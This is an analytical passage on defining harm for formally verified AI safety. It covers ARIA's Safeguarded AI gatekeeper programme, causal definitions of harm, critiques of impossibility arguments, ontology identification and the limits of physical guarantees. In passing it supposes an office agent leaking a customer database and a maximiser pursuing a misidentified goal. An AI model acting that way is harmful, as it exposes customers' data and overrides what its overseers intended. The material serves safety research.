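The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's outputs in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Ammann writes in the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the programme was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such gatekeepers.

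ARIA had set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the machine learning. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he stopped the competition for this funding because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities. The money went to software tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann, who has since become the programme's director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and now aims to make society more resilient.

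ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, gives as one reason that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to verify security-critical components and teams to attack them.

The theory teams in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, whose task is closest to this report's subject, are to define the syntax and meaning of languages for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. The languages should cover discrete and continuous systems, and both known and unknown probabilities. The projects page describes the intended result as one "dissertation-length definition". In August 2026 it listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed.

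In May 2026, Ammann had not yet delivered the definition but hoped to do so before the programme ends in late 2027. Individual results have appeared, including an April 2026 paper on her reading list by two of the theory teams' leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers. It is about combining Lyapunov functions, which certify a system's stability. Combining them would let engineers certify a large system part by part.

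Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. A specification language can have a symbol for "harmful" and rules for calculating with it, but whoever writes the specification must define the term.

### A causal definition of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a starting point in work by one of their co-authors, Joseph Halpern. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a situation by variables, with an equation for how each depends on the others. They add a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility d, which represents what the person could normally expect. An event harms the person if two conditions are met:

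- H1: the actual outcome has a lower utility than d.
- H2: the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

It is a *strict* harm if a third condition is also met for that alternative:

- H3: the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome.

The word "caused" in H2 has a technical meaning. To test whether an event caused an outcome, one replaces the event with the alternative and recalculates the outcome, possibly while holding some other variables at their actual values.

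In the paper's main example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the rules give drivers ten seconds to react and the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. The utilities are 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for hitting the other car. These are the alternatives:

| Alternative to steering into the fence | Held fixed | Utility for Bob |
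|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | nothing | 0 |
| Do nothing | the fact that no collision with the other car occurs | 1 |
| Alert Bob, if he is as good a driver as he claims | nothing | 1 |

Let d be 1. H1 is met because 0.5 is less than 1. The middle row meets H2, so steering into the fence harmed Bob. If the car's only options were the fence and doing nothing, the harm was not strict, because doing nothing would have led to a utility of 0. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified. Bob's model includes a third option, the alert, which makes the harm strict. Beckers and colleagues don't say who is right, but their definition shows that the dispute is about which options the car had.

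The causal definition needs to hold facts fixed to handle cases where one cause acts before another could. Suppose the office agent publishes the customer database a minute before an intruder would have done so. If the agent had done nothing, the data would have become public anyway, so the leak does not count as harmful under a simple comparison with doing nothing. Under the causal definition, we can hold fixed the fact that the intruder did not make the data public, in which case the data would have stayed private if the agent had done nothing. Ammann's comparison with doing nothing would need a similar refinement to count the agent's leak as harmful.

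The main difficulty with the definition is choosing d. Beckers and colleagues compare a man who decides not to give a friend golf clubs with a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. The two cases have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. Yet most people would say the friend is not harmed, and many Americans would say the waiter is. The definition matches both judgments if d includes the tip but not the golf clubs. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing d and regard the flexibility as an advantage, since it lets people state exactly what they disagree about.

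The same flexibility is a risk in a specification for a machine. If the manufacturer sets d to 0.5, H1 fails, and steering into the fence counts as harming nobody. A verifier would accept this value like any other.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm is too permissive. They argue that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient, and that the freedom to choose which facts to hold fixed leads to false accusations. Their own definition compares an action with a default action. Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. The default action is probably the one the doctor took, so there is no harm under Richens and colleagues' definition, although the patient is clearly worse off. Under either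 definition, someone has to decide what is normal.

### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no amount of work on such definitions could ever finish the job. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain one is whether a situation is truly harmful. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows the specification's content, I. Young's theorem is:

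I(O;I) < H(O)

If it is true, every specification leaves some uncertainty about harm. The proof has two premises:

1. The truth about harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks.
2. A perfect specification would fully determine the truth about harm.

The premises contradict the existence of a perfect specification, so the conclusion follows, but the first premise already contains that conclusion. The information that the specification lacks is H(O|I), the entropy of O that remains once I is known. By definition, I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I), so H(O|I) is greater than zero exactly when I(O;I) is less than H(O).

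The premise therefore needs its own argument, because the word "external" doesn't provide one. Suppose a company keeps a list of which of its three files are confidential, and each file independently has an even chance of being on it. The list is external to the agent's specification and has an entropy of three bits. If someone copies the list into the specification, the mutual information between the two is also three bits, so the specification contains all the information in the list. Young compares a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about its territory, but a specification of harm needs only a verdict for each situation.

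Young also argues from ambiguity. If half of all people count emotional distress as harm and half do not, the concept has one bit of "semantic entropy". Young claims that whenever this entropy is above zero, H(O) is too, and infers that a gap must remain. But the list of files shows that H(O) can be positive when there is no gap.

Ambiguity is still a serious problem, for the simpler reason that people can disagree about what is harmful. In Young's example, a medical system must treat either one severely injured patient or five with moderate injuries. If people disagree about which choice does less harm, no single specification can match all their views. They would still disagree if one person made the decision without any formal language. A specification can settle the question by stipulating an answer, and those who disagree can then object to a definite rule.

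Even if the theorem were correct, many useful specifications would still be possible, because an author can forbid more than is necessary. Suppose an agent has four equally likely actions, one of which is harmful, and a rule forbids that action and one harmless one. H(O) is about 0.81 bits, and the rule's verdicts provide about 0.31 bits, so the rule is far from complete, but it still blocks the harmful action.

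Young proposes the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values for better-aligned systems, but the ratio measures how informative a rule is rather than how safe it is. The cautious rule scores 0.38, while a rule that permits only the harmful action and forbids the other three would score a perfect 1, because its verdicts identify the harmful action exactly.

Young's later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, repeats the information-theoretic limit and adds that a simplified form of checking one's own meaning is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are decidable, so the NP-completeness result does not show that this check is impossible.

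### Diamonds and changing world models

Alignment researchers have a version of the problem that doesn't depend on vague words. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, even with unlimited computing power. Diamond has a precise definition, roughly carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. A logician can write this condition in one line with the predicates Carbon(x) and Bonded(x, y).

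The goal can fail when the agent revises its world model. Suppose the agent starts with atoms as its basic objects and later adopts a theory of quantum fields, in which nothing is labelled as an atom. If Carbon(x) then applies to nothing, every plan counts as producing zero diamonds and the goal no longer favours any action. If the agent attaches Carbon(x) to the wrong pattern in the new theory, it will fill the world with something other than diamonds. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the objects a goal refers to in a world model that has different basic parts.

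In 2011, Peter de Blanc proposed translating a goal from an old model to a new one by matching their states so that matched states behave as similarly as possible. This doesn't always give a unique answer, because if a model is symmetrical, two different matchings fit equally well, much as a structure of numbers can satisfy the same formulas as a structure of files.

People have arguably already done what the agent has to do. Chemists kept using the word "diamond" for the same stones after physicists discovered the nucleus and then quantum mechanics. The new theories explained why the old one worked, which made it fairly obvious how to translate the concept. This suggests that ontology identification is often easy for ordinary samples. But a maximiser would look for whatever counts as diamond and can be made with the fewest resources, including cases that no chemist has had to classify. The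 problem is less severe under Dalrymple's rules, because they exclude goals without an upper limit and the designers can keep the verifier's world model fixed.

### Values that refer to a person's own model

John Wentworth named a related difficulty the "pointers problem" in 2020. People mostly care about things in the world rather than their own observations. A customer who asks a company to delete her data wants the data gone, not just a message that convinces her it is. But whether the data is gone is a latent variable in her model of the world. In Wentworth's terms, her values are a function u(X) of such variables, and she chooses what she expects will make u(X) high.

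An AI system with a more detailed model may have no variable that matches X. The customer might think of a deleted file as one that no longer exists. On a disk, deletion usually removes the file's entry from an index and leaves the contents until something overwrites them. Copies may also remain on other servers. The system's model has separate variables for the index entry, the contents and the copies, while the customer has a single variable for all three. There may be no answer to which of them she meant, because she has never distinguished them.

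Wentworth himself has developed the most promising reply, the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world's structure leads very different learners to the same high-level concepts, such as trees or cars. If so, a capable AI system would already have a variable close to the customer's, and developers would only have to find it. The hypothesis is empirical, and it is more plausible for trees than for privacy. Where it fails, someone has to ask the customer whether an unreadable copy on another server would bother her, much as people are shown example traces to help them choose between formulas.

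### Defining the goal by a computation

Researchers in formal-goal alignment try to avoid describing the world at all by defining the goal as the output of a computation, which a formal language can state exactly. In an early proposal from 2012, Paul Christiano defined a utility function as whatever a particular person would eventually write down after thinking for as long as necessary in an idealised, simulated environment. Whoever writes the specification doesn't have to define harm or diamonds, because the simulated person would do it.

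The definition still has to identify the person. Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI, is meant to do so with as little description as possible. It identifies one long and distinctive piece of real data, such as a file containing a question, and then uses the answer the researchers would have produced if the file had contained a different question. The mathematics must locate that file within a hypothesis about the entire universe and define what "would have" means there. The pointers problem therefore still applies, but to one file instead of everything people value, and a long random file is much easier to identify than happiness.

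A more serious objection is that nobody could run the computation. The AI system would have to estimate the result, and people could not check its estimate against the definition. The methods for testing specifications require people to inspect the results on examples. Since nobody could compute those results here, the specification's author would approve a formula without knowing whether it defines a utility function that anyone would want.

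### Guarantees about the physical world

Critics of formal verification doubt that proofs can support strong claims about physical events. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate models and data about initial conditions, which are very difficult to obtain. He adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades.

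Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. Even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
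- An AI system can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The formula in the first reply also shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken. If ε is one in a thousand, the limit is about 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. Justifying the value of ε also takes evidence from the world, not a proof. The second reply shows at most that an accurate model could exist inside a powerful AI system, but the proposal needs a model that people can inspect and trust. A dangerous system also needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof must cover everything the system might do. The third reply seems right, but it is a better argument for writing assumptions down than for calling the result a guarantee.

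A better defence is to promise less. Dalrymple and colleagues list tasks they consider achievable soon, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. For a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the specification is a string comparison. Their more ambitious version would reject any sequence that could be used to make something harmful, and would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson's objection applies fully to that version. It hardly applies to the fixed list, but the list does not protect anyone from a pathogen that isn't on it.

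Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives an even narrower example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A program extracted the algorithm that a neural network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it in Python, and researchers then proved in Dafny that the Python version adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark uses the example to argue that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds. But addition has an exact mathematical definition, so the example doesn't address the difficulty of defining harm. Hatfield-Dodds, who supports formal verification as one method among several, complains in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that many papers in the field claim substantially more than they should.

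Good evidence supports the modest version. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA's programme has moved towards this kind of problem by turning to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has suggested a verified firewall as its first demonstration. ARIA's stated reason for the change is the speed of AI progress, not the critics' arguments.

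Even software depends on the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had not modelled. They propose extending specifications down to the chips and sensors, and monitoring the running system so that a simpler backup controller takes over if there are signs that the world model is wrong. The backup controller needs a specification too, but "bring the car to a stop at the side of the road" is much easier to write than a definition of harm.
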